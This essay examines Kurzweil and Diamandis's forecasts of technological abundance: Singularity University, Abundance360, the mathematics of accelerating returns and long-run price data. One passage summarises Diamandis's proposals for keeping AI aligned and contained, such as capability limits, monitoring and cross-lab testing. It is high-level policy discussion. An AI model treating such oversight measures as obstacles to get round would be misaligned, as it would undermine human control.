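# Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis on technological abundance

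## Who Kurzweil and Diamandis are and what they mean by abundance

Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis are American technologists who expect technology to make everyone's basic needs cheap to meet within a few decades. They argue that the falling price of computing will lead to food, energy, schooling and medicine for the whole world. Kurzweil worked out the forecast, and Diamandis has spent most of the past two decades spreading it through books, prizes, a school and a members' conference.

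Kurzweil first became known as an inventor of early machines for text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesis. He holds the US National Medal of Technology and Innovation and works at Google with the title Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. He is now better known for his books about the future, especially *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil defines the Singularity as the event in which people merge with AI. He expects them to connect their brains to layers of virtual neurons running on remote computers, and so gain millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. He took the word from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a function has no defined value (as when one divides by zero), and from physics, where it refers to the centre of a black hole. He uses it as a metaphor for a change too radical for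 people with today's intelligence to comprehend, and does not think that rates of change will become infinite.

Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity will follow around 2045. According to *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), the earlier date goes back to 1999, when Kurzweil tied general machine intelligence to hardware capable of a trillion operations a second. He bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. People who expect a Singularity and think humanity can make it go well are known as Singularitarians.

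Diamandis came to the subject from spaceflight. Friend (2025), in the New Yorker profile *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, reports that he has a medical degree from Harvard and a master's in aerospace engineering from MIT, does not work in either field, and has founded about two dozen businesses. His best-known creation is XPRIZE, a foundation that offers large cash awards for technical feats. He got the idea from Charles Lindbergh's account of his flight to Paris, and was impressed that aviators had together spent $400,000 pursuing a $25,000 prize. In 1996 he offered $10 million for advances in commercial spaceflight, and a team backed by Paul Allen of Microsoft won the prize eight years later.

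In 2005 Diamandis read *The Singularity Is Near* and decided, he told Friend, to drop "all this linear shit in the space business". Linear growth adds the same amount at every step, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, and he has stressed the difference ever since. A later meeting with Kurzweil gave him his other theme, abundance. Far more solar energy reaches the Earth than people can use in its raw form, so they are limited by their means of capturing it. He concluded that technology could make anything abundant, as it might do with usable solar energy.

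### *Abundance*, the book of 2012

Diamandis developed the idea with the science journalist Steven Kotler in *Abundance: The Future Is Better Than You Think*, published in February 2012. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, they write that, seen through technology, "few resources are truly scarce, they're mainly inaccessible". Their example is aluminium, which was locked up in bauxite ore until electrolysis released it. Seawater could similarly become a source of fresh water once someone finds a good enough way to remove the salt.

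Diamandis and Kotler's claim is less radical than it sounds because it fits the economist's definition of scarcity, under which a thing is scarce if people must give something up to get it. By that definition, usable water is scarce even beside a sea if desalination costs too much. Diamandis and Kotler add the prediction that technology will keep lowering costs until access stops being a problem, so their thesis depends on what happens to prices.

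Their idea of abundance is modest. "We're not talking about Rolls-Royces and Trump Towers," Kotler told Kirkus Reviews in an interview about the book. He meant a world in which everyone has clean water, nutritious food, affordable housing, education, health care and energy, and is free to do more interesting things than survive.

Diamandis and Kotler arrange these needs in a pyramid, as Kate Vander Wiede describes in her Christian Science Monitor review of *Abundance* (2012). Food, water and shelter form the base. Energy, education, and communications with access to information are in the middle, and health care and freedom are at the top. The 2014 edition of the book has a chapter each on water, food, energy, education, health care and freedom. It has no chapter on housing, although shelter is part of the base and housing is the largest expense for many households.

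Four forces are supposed to fill the pyramid:

- **Exponential technology.** Kotler's illustration is a walk. Thirty ordinary steps take a person across a room; thirty steps that each double the one before cover about a billion metres.
- **Do-it-yourself innovators.** Small groups can now attempt work that once needed a government or a large company. The authors' favourite case is the inventor Dean Kamen, whose Slingshot machine purifies almost any water.
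- **Technophilanthropists.** These are people who made fortunes in technology and spend them on global problems. Almost 70 signatories had joined the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away half their wealth, by July 2011.
- **The "rising billion".** The phrase covers the world's poorest four billion people, as customers and as contributors. Kotler expected three billion people to come online within five to ten years.

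Of the four forces, only technology has a mechanism that would push prices down year after year. The other three determine who applies it, who funds it and who buys it.

Diamandis and Kotler hold that every item in the pyramid is achievable within 25 years of the book's publication in 2012, or by 2037. More than half of that time has now passed. Vander Wiede was convinced and found "no hype" in the book, while Kirkus Reviews thought it "a touch starry-eyed" but a dream worth nurturing.

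Kurzweil's influence is plain from the chapter titles. Diamandis and Kotler called their fifth chapter "Ray Kurzweil and the Go-Fast Button" and their sixth "The Singularity Is Nearer", a title Kurzweil used twelve years later. In 2025 the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson published a different book called *Abundance*, about how regulation and weak government keep America from building enough homes, clean energy and infrastructure.

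Put as premises, what Kurzweil and Diamandis share is this:

1. Computing gets exponentially cheaper.
2. Other goods become information products, and their prices follow computing down.
3. Cheaper goods make everyone better off.

An information product here means a good whose cost lies mostly in knowledge and design, and little in materials, land or labour. Photographs became one when cameras stopped using film. Kotler gave all three premises in one answer to Kirkus Reviews: a computer that once filled a room now fits in a pocket, biotechnology, robotics and 3D printing are on the same kind of curve, and so everyone will have what only the very rich have today. Each premise can be false even if the one before it is true. A reader may accept that computing has become vastly cheaper but doubt that a flat in London will, or accept both and ask what happens to the wages of the people who used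 to build the flat. The 2037 deadline makes the argument harder still to defend, because the premises have to be true soon.

### Singularity University

Diamandis pitched Kurzweil the idea of a school over dinner in 2008, according to Singularity University's *Education for exponential times*. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) reported that he said at the launch that the idea came from *The Singularity Is Near*. The founders met on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and NASA (2009) announced the following February that it would lease the school space there. NASA's release listed the director of Ames among the founders. NASA then clarified that he had hosted the founding conference and given advice, and that no NASA employee had a financial interest in the school or a role in running it.

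Singularity University's money came from Silicon Valley. Diamandis wrote in HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009) that its corporate founders were Google and the investment firm ePlanet Ventures, alongside a dozen individuals. Friend counts Larry Page, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk among its funders and supporters.

The first curriculum centred on a nine-week graduate programme covering ten fields, from nanotechnology to law and finance. Students were to learn one another's disciplines and then look for ways to tackle poverty, hunger and pandemics. The school also offered a three-day course for chief executives and a ten-day course for managers. According to the Wikipedia article *Singularity Group*, a few companies grew out of the school, including Matternet, which a group there launched in 2011 to carry goods by drone in countries without good roads.

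The school began as a nonprofit and later became Singularity Education Group, a California benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to a social purpose. It kept using the name Singularity University day to day, though it is not an accredited university.

In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation into Singularity Group's conduct. The article *Singularity Group* lists among the magazine's findings an allegation that a teacher sexually harassed a student. Within two days the chief executive responded in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*. Nail (2018) argued that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organisation and people who had since left, and said that outside audits had repeatedly found the company's employment practices compliant. He also disputed the account of Google's funding, writing that Google had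 given less to the Global Solutions Program because the school had already decided to suspend and rebuild it, and that Google still supported another of the school's initiatives. He attributed the departure of 14 employees to the same decision.

The two sides agreed that Google had cut its support but disagreed about why and by how much. Later reporting fits the magazine's version better. A Bloomberg report from November 2019, excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* (2019), described an "extended decline" in which Singularity University had lost Google's yearly grant and faced accusations of discrimination, embezzlement and sexual assault. Nail was leaving after eight years. A person familiar with the matter said about 60 jobs were being cut, and many of those affected heard the news at a company summit in Athens.

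In 2026 the school sells executive education. Its main course runs for five days in a hotel in Mountain View and costs $15,900, excluding the room, according to Singularity University's *April 2026 Cohort*. About 100 people attend each time. Of these, 21 per cent work in finance, 18 per cent in consumer businesses, 16 per cent in manufacturing, and 13 per cent each in technology and government. The school also sells custom programmes for companies, a three-day course on biotechnology, and online courses, launched in 2025, that start at $449. It claims more than 15,000 alumni in over 100 countries. It still teaches Kurzweil's view of accelerating change, but the courses it advertises no longer include the nine weeks on hunger and poverty, and a typical customer now comes to learn how technology will affect their employer's business.

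### Abundance360 and Diamandis's commercial interest

Diamandis grew frustrated with the school and in 2013 started Abundance360, a members' forum with an annual summit. Friend writes that the forum was so similar to Singularity University that the school was "all but forced" to buy it.

The January 2021 summit got more press than any other. Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review, in an investigation reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2021), found that Diamandis had held it indoors and mostly without masks while California banned gatherings. At least 84 people attended, and at least 20 people, including some attendees' relatives, caught Covid-19. Singularity University had postponed its own in-person programme, and its head of content had warned Diamandis in writing against going ahead. Diamandis published an apology that also defended his precautions.

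Business has recovered well since then. Abundance360's *Abundance Application* offers membership for 2026–27 at $12,500, $27,500 or $55,000 a year, and the most expensive tier has a waiting list. An earlier Abundance360 page, for 2026, listed the three tiers at $10,000, $23,500 and $45,000, so the fees have risen by 17 to 25 per cent. The forum has more than 600 members, who would bring in at least $7.5 million a year even if they all paid the lowest listed fee. Abundance360 promises to help members "accelerate their wealth" as well as their impact on the world.

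Diamandis has a financial stake in the technologies he promotes, beyond his speaking fees. Friend reports that he charges $250,000 for a speech abroad and $70,000 for one near his home. He is also a partner in venture funds for AI and biotechnology, and he co-founded Fountain Life, a chain of clinics that charges $21,500 a year and helped to sponsor the 2025 summit. Investors on his "Platinum Trip" pay $70,000 each to meet longevity scientists, invest in their therapies and secure those therapies for themselves. He publishes business news in the same newsletter as his forecasts. In *The Age of Programmable Biology*, Diamandis (2026) first describes the falling cost of reading a genome, then announces the launch of NeoGenesis Capital, his own venture to invest in the field.

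Diamandis does not hide any of this. "I'm a walking conflict of interest, but I announce them!" he told Friend. His conflicts matter more for which data he picks and how hard he tests them than for the accuracy of his price data, which anyone can check. Friend calls him "a generous grader" of other people's claims and gives an example. When Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, speculated that AI might double the human life span in five to ten years, Diamandis immediately began to cite the remark as confirmation, although Amodei had hedged it and has no expertise in medicine. Diamandis's forecasts therefore deserve about as much weight as a fund manager's view of a sector he is invested in.

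### Where the two stand in late 2026

In September, Kurzweil still expected a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045, with 2029 as the milestone before it, according to the Hungarian news site ma.hu in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). He also expects science to reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2032, Gefen (2026) reports in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*. At that point, science would add at least a year of healthy life for every year a person lives. Gefen adds that scientists are far from convinced.

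Diamandis has moved his deadline for abundance forward to 2035. He and the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross wrote *Solve Everything: Achieving Abundance by 2035*, a book-length manifesto that they released free online. Wissner-Gross summarises it under the title *Solve Everything* in his newsletter, The Innermost Loop. They argue that expert attention is the scarce resource and that AI will supply it at a price that falls toward the cost of the electricity. They expect AI to solve problems in mathematics, code and physics in 2026–27, in chemistry, materials and biology by 2031, and in energy, climate, food and infrastructure by 2035. They say each field needs a measurable target and a payment for whoever hits it, much like an XPRIZE. Two of their three scenarios allow for failure, one in which institutions absorb AI without much changing and another in which a safety incident freezes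 progress.

Diamandis and Kotler also published *We Are as Gods: A Survival Guide for the Age of Abundance* in April 2026. Kirkus Reviews describes it as "a self-help manifesto for an AI-shaped future", concerned with the mismatch between ancient brains and new tools. By August, Diamandis was conceding that the public had yet to feel the benefits. In *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem*, Diamandis (2026) endorses a reader's advice that technology companies should "prove out the abundance thesis" in health, housing, education and the cost of living, with results that people can see in their daily lives. This is a fair test, and his endorsement implies that the companies have not yet passed it.

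Diamandis's essay of 30 November, *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (Diamandis, 2026), is about whether people can keep AI aligned with their interests. In 2012 he and Kotler had dealt with the dangers of exponential technology in an appendix. Now he writes that the next 18 months will probably shape the century. He also responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had just debated the matter with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Harari doubts that people can keep godlike machines as slaves. Diamandis replies that a superintelligence could have its own interests and still support ours, and he compares the relationship, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton does, to that between a mother and her infant.

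Harari had also suggested that abundance will come either to AI or to humanity. Diamandis calls this a false choice because an AI that wants more energy has good reason to help build fusion plants and solar power in space, which would also make food, water and health care cheaper for people. This shows that humans and machines could both want a larger supply, but it doesn't settle who gets the energy once the plants exist. If the machines' demand grows faster than the supply, they will bid up the price, and energy will become more expensive for people even as production rises. Diamandis answers that humans must write the AI's goals.

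He proposes that AI should aim to give everyone the food, water, energy, health care and education they need. This goal repeats most of the pyramid but omits housing, which was on the list in 2012.

To get there, Diamandis wants AI companies to "pace the frontier", by which he means advancing at a controlled speed without a sudden stop. He backs a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that all laboratories track the same measure of their models' capabilities and agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor the models' behaviour well enough. He likes Elon Musk's suggestion that rival laboratories test one another's models before release, since competitors have a strong motive to find faults. He also asks each company to publish, every quarter, the share of its computing power that it uses for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

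## Whether computing keeps getting cheaper at an accelerating rate

Nobody in this dispute denies that computing has become vastly cheaper. Kurzweil also holds that the price is falling at an accelerating rate, so that the amount of computing a dollar buys takes less and less time to double. This is double exponential growth, whereas ordinary exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. His boldest forecasts depend on growth being double exponential. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress, not 100.

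### The equations

Kurzweil argued for the law in an essay, *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and gave the mathematics four years later in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. With a and b as constants, he assumes:

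V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = abW, whose solution is W = W₀e^(abt). Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially.

The equation V = aW assumes that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil considers this conservative because independent innovations multiply one another. For example, a better circuit and a better algorithm each speed up a machine that already has the other. The equation dW/dt = bV is harder to accept. It assumes that engineers gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have, which would be true only if calculation, rather than people, factories or experiments, limited research, and if discoveries did not get harder as the easy ones ran out.

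To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that N also grows exponentially, as N₀e^(gt). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, so that dW/dt = abN₀e^(gt)W. The solution is:

ln W = constant + (abN₀/g)e^(gt)

In this equation the logarithm of W grows exponentially, which is what "double exponential" means. All the acceleration comes from N. If spending on computing levelled off, W would grow only at an ordinary exponential rate, and spending on computing cannot grow faster than the whole economy forever.

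The result is also fragile. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W raised to some power p, Kurzweil's equations require p to be exactly one. He shows that if p is above one, W becomes infinite at a finite date, and he rejects this because matter and energy seem to be finite. He does not work through the case where p is below one, where each discovery makes the next a little harder. In that case, W grows more slowly than any exponential if N is constant. If N grows exponentially at the rate g, W eventually grows exponentially at the rate g/(1 − p). So with slightly diminishing returns, exponentially growing spending produces ordinary exponential growth without acceleration.

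### Testing the 2005 formula

None of this fixes the constants. For those Kurzweil fitted a curve to twentieth-century machines. With S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The formula puts S at about 10^16 in 2023. Kurzweil takes 10^16 calculations per second as the capacity of a human brain, so 2023 was his date for when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing. The formula gives 10^21 in 2037, when a brain's worth would cost one cent, and passes 10^26 in 2049, when $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains. The appendix gives the same dates.

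It also gives 10^10.69 for 2005 and 10^16.03 for 2023, a predicted gain of about 221,000 times. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the earlier book came out. The actual gain was about a twentieth of the predicted one. A gain of 11,200 times over 18 years is a doubling every 16 months, the figure he gives in the same book. In 2005 he had written that computing power was doubling every year.

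William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built a separate price series from 253 devices, starting with clerks who added by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he found that the price of computing power fell by 50.7 per cent a year from 1969 to 2005. That rate is in natural logarithms and is equivalent to a yearly fall of 40 per cent, or a doubling of computing per dollar every 16.4 months. His estimate of the pace is close to Kurzweil's, though they studied different periods and used different methods.

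The table compares the doubling times implied by Nordhaus's rates for each decade with those implied by Kurzweil's formula. The last row uses Kurzweil's own figure because Nordhaus's data stop in 2006.

| Period | Measured doubling time (months) | Doubling time in the 2005 formula (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 18 | 27 |
| 1955–65 | 20 | 24 |
| 1965–75 | 23 | 21 |
| 1975–85 | 39 | 18 |
| 1985–95 | 11 | 16 |
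| 1995–2006 | 14 | 14 |
| 2005–23 | 16 | 12 |

In 2005 there was some reason to see acceleration in these numbers, because computing had become cheaper much faster since the mid-1980s than before. But the doubling time has risen and fallen since 1945 instead of shortening steadily as in the formula, and on this comparison it lengthened again after 2005. Kurzweil's own data fit his claim better. He reports a gain of 1.6 trillion times since 1959, which implies a doubling every 20 months up to 2005 and every 16 months afterwards. That is some acceleration, but less than in the formula, where the doubling time fell from 18 months to 12 over the same two periods.

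Much of the century's apparent acceleration comes from its first half. According to the formula, computing per dollar rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. In Nordhaus's series, the typical cost fell less than sixfold between the late nineteenth century and the 1940s, partly because he includes the cost of operating the machines. He finds a sharp break around 1944, from slow to very fast progress, and warns that the data before 1945 are subject to large errors. A single shift from slow to fast progress gives no reason to expect a further speed-up, although a smooth curve drawn through both periods looks much like continuous acceleration.

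The missing acceleration matters a good deal for the date of the Singularity. The blog essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that Kurzweil's best machine in 2023 managed about 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000, two orders of magnitude short of the 10^16 he had predicted. Slower growth explains a factor of 20, and most of the rest comes from a formula whose values were already too high in 2005. If computing per dollar doubles every 16 months, $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in about 2032, nine years later than he predicted. The essay also notes that in Kurzweil's case for 2045, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. At the 16-month pace, it would buy about 10^19 by then and 10^26 only in the 2070s.

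Kurzweil's defenders could answer that the main text of the 2005 book was more careful than the appendix. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a research group's reconstruction of his argument, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, a hundredth of what the formula gives. That forecast may prove only a few years too early. But to reach 10^26 by 2045, computing per dollar would then have to double about every five months, and neither man's data shows it doing so for long.

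### What the chart measures

Kurzweil's chart includes only machines that set a record for computing power per dollar, from Konrad Zuse's Z2 in 1939 to Google's TPU v5e in 2023. The line cannot fall because the chart leaves out any machine that offers worse value than the previous record holder. This is reasonable for showing what the best machines can do, but most buyers do not buy those machines.

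Broader samples show a marked slowdown. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 with standard benchmarks and release prices for ordinary processors. They report base-ten logarithmic rates, which look much smaller than the equivalent percentages. Converted to percentages, the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell by 36 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, by 19 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, and by only 3 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022. The last figure is lowered by one of the four benchmarks, on which costs rose. On the other three, costs fell by 5 to 11 per cent a year.

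Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, did better. Using data on 470 GPUs from the research institute Epoch AI, Coyle and Hampton found that the price of computing fell 28 per cent a year before 2015 and 17 per cent a year afterwards. At the later rate, computing per dollar doubles every 3.7 years. AI Impacts got the same figure from a series that tracks hardware near the top of the market up to early 2017. This is almost three times as long as Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months.

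Part of the gap comes from number formats. Coyle and Hampton count GPU calculations on 32-bit numbers throughout. Kurzweil's last machine, the TPU v5e, is a neural-network chip that works with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which take less circuitry. If using 8 bits instead of 32 gave it a fourfold advantage, removing that advantage would cut the gain since 2005 from 11,200 times to 2,800 and raise the doubling time to 19 months. So the number format can explain some of the gap but not most of it. Kurzweil could fairly reply that neural networks work well on short numbers, so cheap 8-bit arithmetic is a real gain for AI. But that gain is limited, because a number can't be shorter than one bit.

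### Stalled clocks, S-curves and the rising cost of research

*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* lists microprocessor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, among the exponential trends Kurzweil plotted in his 2005 book. Its growth stalled at about the time the book appeared. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and fit more of them into the same area without using more power, a regularity known as Dennard scaling. When that ended, faster chips became too hot.

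Chip makers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. In Coyle and Hampton's data, the time a machine took to finish a single task improved more slowly after 2005, but the number of tasks it could get through at once kept improving at the old rate until about 2015. The cheap computing that resulted was parallel, so it helped most with work that people can split into many pieces. AI benefited because training a neural network is work of that kind, while plenty of other software gained much less.

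The stall fits a general objection that Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, has raised against Kurzweil. Technologies follow S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it approaches a limit. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so no one can tell from it where the limit is. Kurzweil accepts that each technology has its S-curve, but he argues that when one technology flattens, another takes over, as vacuum tubes took over from relays and transistors from vacuum tubes. He writes in the 2024 book that the law held before there were transistors, and he expects it to hold when something else replaces them.

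New computing technologies have replaced old ones several times, and anyone who predicted the end of progress in 1955 because vacuum tubes were reaching their limits would have been wrong. But there are only a few such cases. Nordhaus adds that the enormous gains since the 1970s all came from one basic technology, the microprocessor, so there is no recent example of a full replacement. Even if a successor is coming, we can't infer when it will arrive. If it came ten years late, the forecasts for 2045 would fail even though the long-run curve might look fine.

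Progress has also come to require more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists estimated that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year while the number of transistors grew by 35 per cent. If research effort stands in for N in the equation with diminishing returns, these rates make p about 0.8. Returns therefore diminish only slightly, but enough to turn Kurzweil's double exponential into an ordinary one, which depends on hiring more researchers every year.

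This seems the best single explanation of the record. It predicts fairly steady exponential improvement for as long as the industry keeps expanding its research, and a slowdown when that expansion stops. Kurzweil's equations predict an acceleration that is mostly absent from the data since 2005.

### AI models and memory chips

Better software makes computing cheaper, as does better hardware. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, transcribed on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that hardware had improved 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, doubling about every 18 months on average. He added that one should multiply this by the gains from better software.

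The falling price of using language models supports Kurzweil here. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. GPUs had been getting cheaper by less than a fifth each year, so nearly all of this fall must have come from smaller and better-trained models, more efficient software and competition between sellers. The fall is far faster than any on Kurzweil's chart. But the estimate covers only a few years of a young market, and it tracks the price of abilities that earlier models already had. A customer who always wants the newest model, and has it work longer on each problem, may end up paying more.

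From late 2025, however, the price of ordinary memory chips rose steeply as manufacturers shifted capacity towards the special memory that AI chips need. Coyle and Hampton had found a smaller rise in costs after 2015, on only one benchmark, and they suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the price of suitable processors. Shortages of this kind usually end when new factories open, and a few years of higher prices would hardly show on a chart that covers a trillionfold change. But Kurzweil's equations treat growing spending on computing (N) purely as a source of knowledge, when it also adds to demand, which raises prices until supply catches up. N can therefore work against his law in the short run.

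### The 2029 forecast as evidence

Kurzweil's best-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, has held up much better than his formula. By his account, about 80 per cent of the experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed that such AI would come but thought it would take a century. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that people might have built superintelligent AI "a century hence", but he thought this less likely than enthusiasts did. As of late 2026, AI systems do mathematical research and write software at a level few people can match, and 2029 looks like a sensible guess.

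Kurzweil deserves credit for getting the date right. His wider record is mixed, as he tends to be right about the direction of change but to expect it too early. That makes this success more notable but also harder to attribute to a reliable method. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports two volunteer reviews of predictions he made in 1999. The volunteers judged 42 per cent of those for 2009 true and 24 per cent of those for 2019, although some that missed the 2009 date came true later.

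AI arrived roughly on time, but that does not necessarily support Kurzweil's law. He derived the date from a forecast of cheap hardware, and the hardware turned out to be about a hundred times more expensive than his formula allowed. One reason AI arrived anyway may be that human-level ability requires fewer than the 10^16 calculations per second he assumed. Another is that companies spent heavily on it. Kurzweil's 2024 book puts corporate investment in AI at $189 billion in 2022, thirteen times the figure of a decade earlier, and companies with budgets that large do not need a brain's worth of computing to cost only $1,000. Better algorithms also helped, so the falling price of computing was only one of several causes.

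In 2011 Paul Allen of Microsoft and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough to produce human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought it would also need the right software, and that to write it people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They doubted that anyone would manage this by 2045. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of his book.

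Allen and Greaves were right that software mattered, but they overestimated how hard it would be to get. Researchers took the third route, largely letting neural networks learn from data what nobody knew how to write down. Kurzweil points out that the idea of many-layered networks dates from the 1960s but was impractical until computing became cheap enough in the 2010s. By his figures, a dollar bought 2.8 billion times as much computing in 2016 as in 1969. Modern AI would not exist without that fall in price, but a steady exponential rate of decline was enough to produce it.

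AI could still make Kurzweil's law more accurate than it has been. His equations assume that knowledge of how to build computers grows at a rate proportional to the computing available (dW/dt = bV). This has been a weak assumption because engineers did most of the thinking and computers only helped. If AI systems take over chip design, the assumption will hold, and the doubling time should start shrinking. Hardware prices up to 2023 are too early to show this effect.

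## Whether the price of everything else follows computing

Kurzweil expects that the value of almost any product will eventually come from the information it contains. Music changed first, when records became data files. In the Barcelona talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that housing and clothing would follow, and that information technology's "50% annual deflation rate" would then lower the cost of everything.

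Kurzweil has used the 50 per cent figure for a long time. In a lecture, Kurzweil (2007) said that a dollar bought twice as much electronics every year, which halves the price of a given amount, and that the same held for genetic data and databases of all kinds. But the doubling time of 16 months in his 2024 book means a fall of about 41 per cent a year. In his genetics example, the price fell more slowly still. Reading one base pair, a single letter of DNA, cost $10 in 1990 and a penny in 2007, a fall of a third each year. All these rates are remarkable, but the differences compound. After ten years, a price that halves annually is about a thousandth of what it was, while one that falls by 41 per cent a year is about a 180th.

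A bigger difficulty is that design is only part of the price of a shirt, which also covers cotton, sewing, shipping and shop rent. If computing makes the design free, the other costs remain, and the shirt gets cheaper only once. For its price to keep falling with the price of computing, information such as the design would have to account for nearly all of its cost.

### Dematerialization, demonetization and the smartphone

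In *Bold*, his 2015 book with Kotler, Diamandis describes the process from the customer's side. In his account, a technology that becomes digital starts deceptively slowly and then disrupts an industry. Next it dematerializes, meaning that a separate object such as a camera becomes a function of another device, and demonetizes, meaning that its price falls to almost nothing. Eventually nearly everyone has it.

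His usual example is the smartphone. A table in *Abundance* lists the devices that a 2011 phone replaced and gives their launch prices, mostly from the 1980s, in 2011 dollars. The prices add up to $902,605, according to the blog post *Radical cheapness* (2012). A corporate videoconferencing system and an early satellite-navigation receiver account for about 96 per cent of the total. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2012), Diamandis and Kotler count what a well-off American household owned around 1992, from a stereo to a set of encyclopedias, and say it easily comes to more than $10,000. The marketing company WebpageFX calculated a total of $32,136,910 for 1985, Fortune (2016) reports.

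The highest of these totals is about 3,000 times the lowest, because each depends on which items the compiler included and the date of the prices used. Adding up launch prices also overstates the gain. Someone who declined to buy a navigation receiver for $119,900 in 1982 valued it at less than that, so the old price is only an upper limit on what the phone's map is worth to them.

Econlib's readers disputed even the modest total. One noted that his family had bought its cameras and clocks over 20 years and kept them, whereas people replace a phone every year or two. Another calculated that two iPhones with their service plans cost $6,400 over five years. A third replied that mobile service had cost money in 1992 too, and that the 16 gigabytes of storage in his phone would have cost $64,000 then. All three have a point. The phone gives its owner far more than the old devices did, but it has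 not cut the household's spending by $10,000, let alone $900,000.

### Where prices have collapsed

The best evidence for Kurzweil and Diamandis comes from goods other than computers. Kurzweil says solar cells have become 99.7 per cent cheaper per watt since 1975, and by 2025 Chinese factories were selling finished panels for around 10 cents a watt. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, and manufacturers have since advertised sequencing for about $100 a genome. BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that lithium-ion battery packs cost $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, less than a tenth of their price in 2010.

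The price of light has the longest record. Nordhaus, the economist who compiled the long series on computing, worked out that in 1800 a person had to work several hours to buy enough candles to match an hour of light from a modern 100-watt bulb. By 1992, buying that much light took less than a second of work. LEDs have since made light cheaper still, and an LED bulb that sold for about $40 in the early 2010s now costs a couple of dollars.

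| Good | Period | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | 2001–22 | 44% |
| Computing, on Kurzweil's figures | 2005–23 | 41% |
| Lithium-ion battery packs | 2010–25 | about 15% |
| Solar cells | 1975–2024 | 11% |
| Light, measured in hours of work | 1800–1992 | 5% |

Only DNA sequencing has fallen in price as fast as computing. Solar cells, which Kurzweil cites most often, take about six years to halve in price. That is far slower than a fall of 50 per cent a year, though it has been enough to transform the electricity industry.

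Larger samples show the same spread. Béla Nagy and three colleagues, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), tested several formulas on the price histories of 62 technologies. Two did best. Moore's law, in its general form, has cost c falling exponentially with time t. Wright's law has cost falling by a fixed percentage whenever the total number of units ever made, x, doubles:

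Moore: c = c₀e^(−mt)

Wright: c = c₀x^(−w)

If x grows exponentially at the rate g, Wright's law becomes c = c₀e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. This is why the two formulas forecast almost equally well, with Wright's slightly ahead. However, they have different implications for housing and food. Solar panels get roughly 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of total output, which has happened every few years. Old, widely used goods have already had most of their doublings. If houses also got 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling, but the total number ever built grew by 2 per cent a year, that total would take 35 years to double and houses would get cheaper by only about 0.6 per cent a year.

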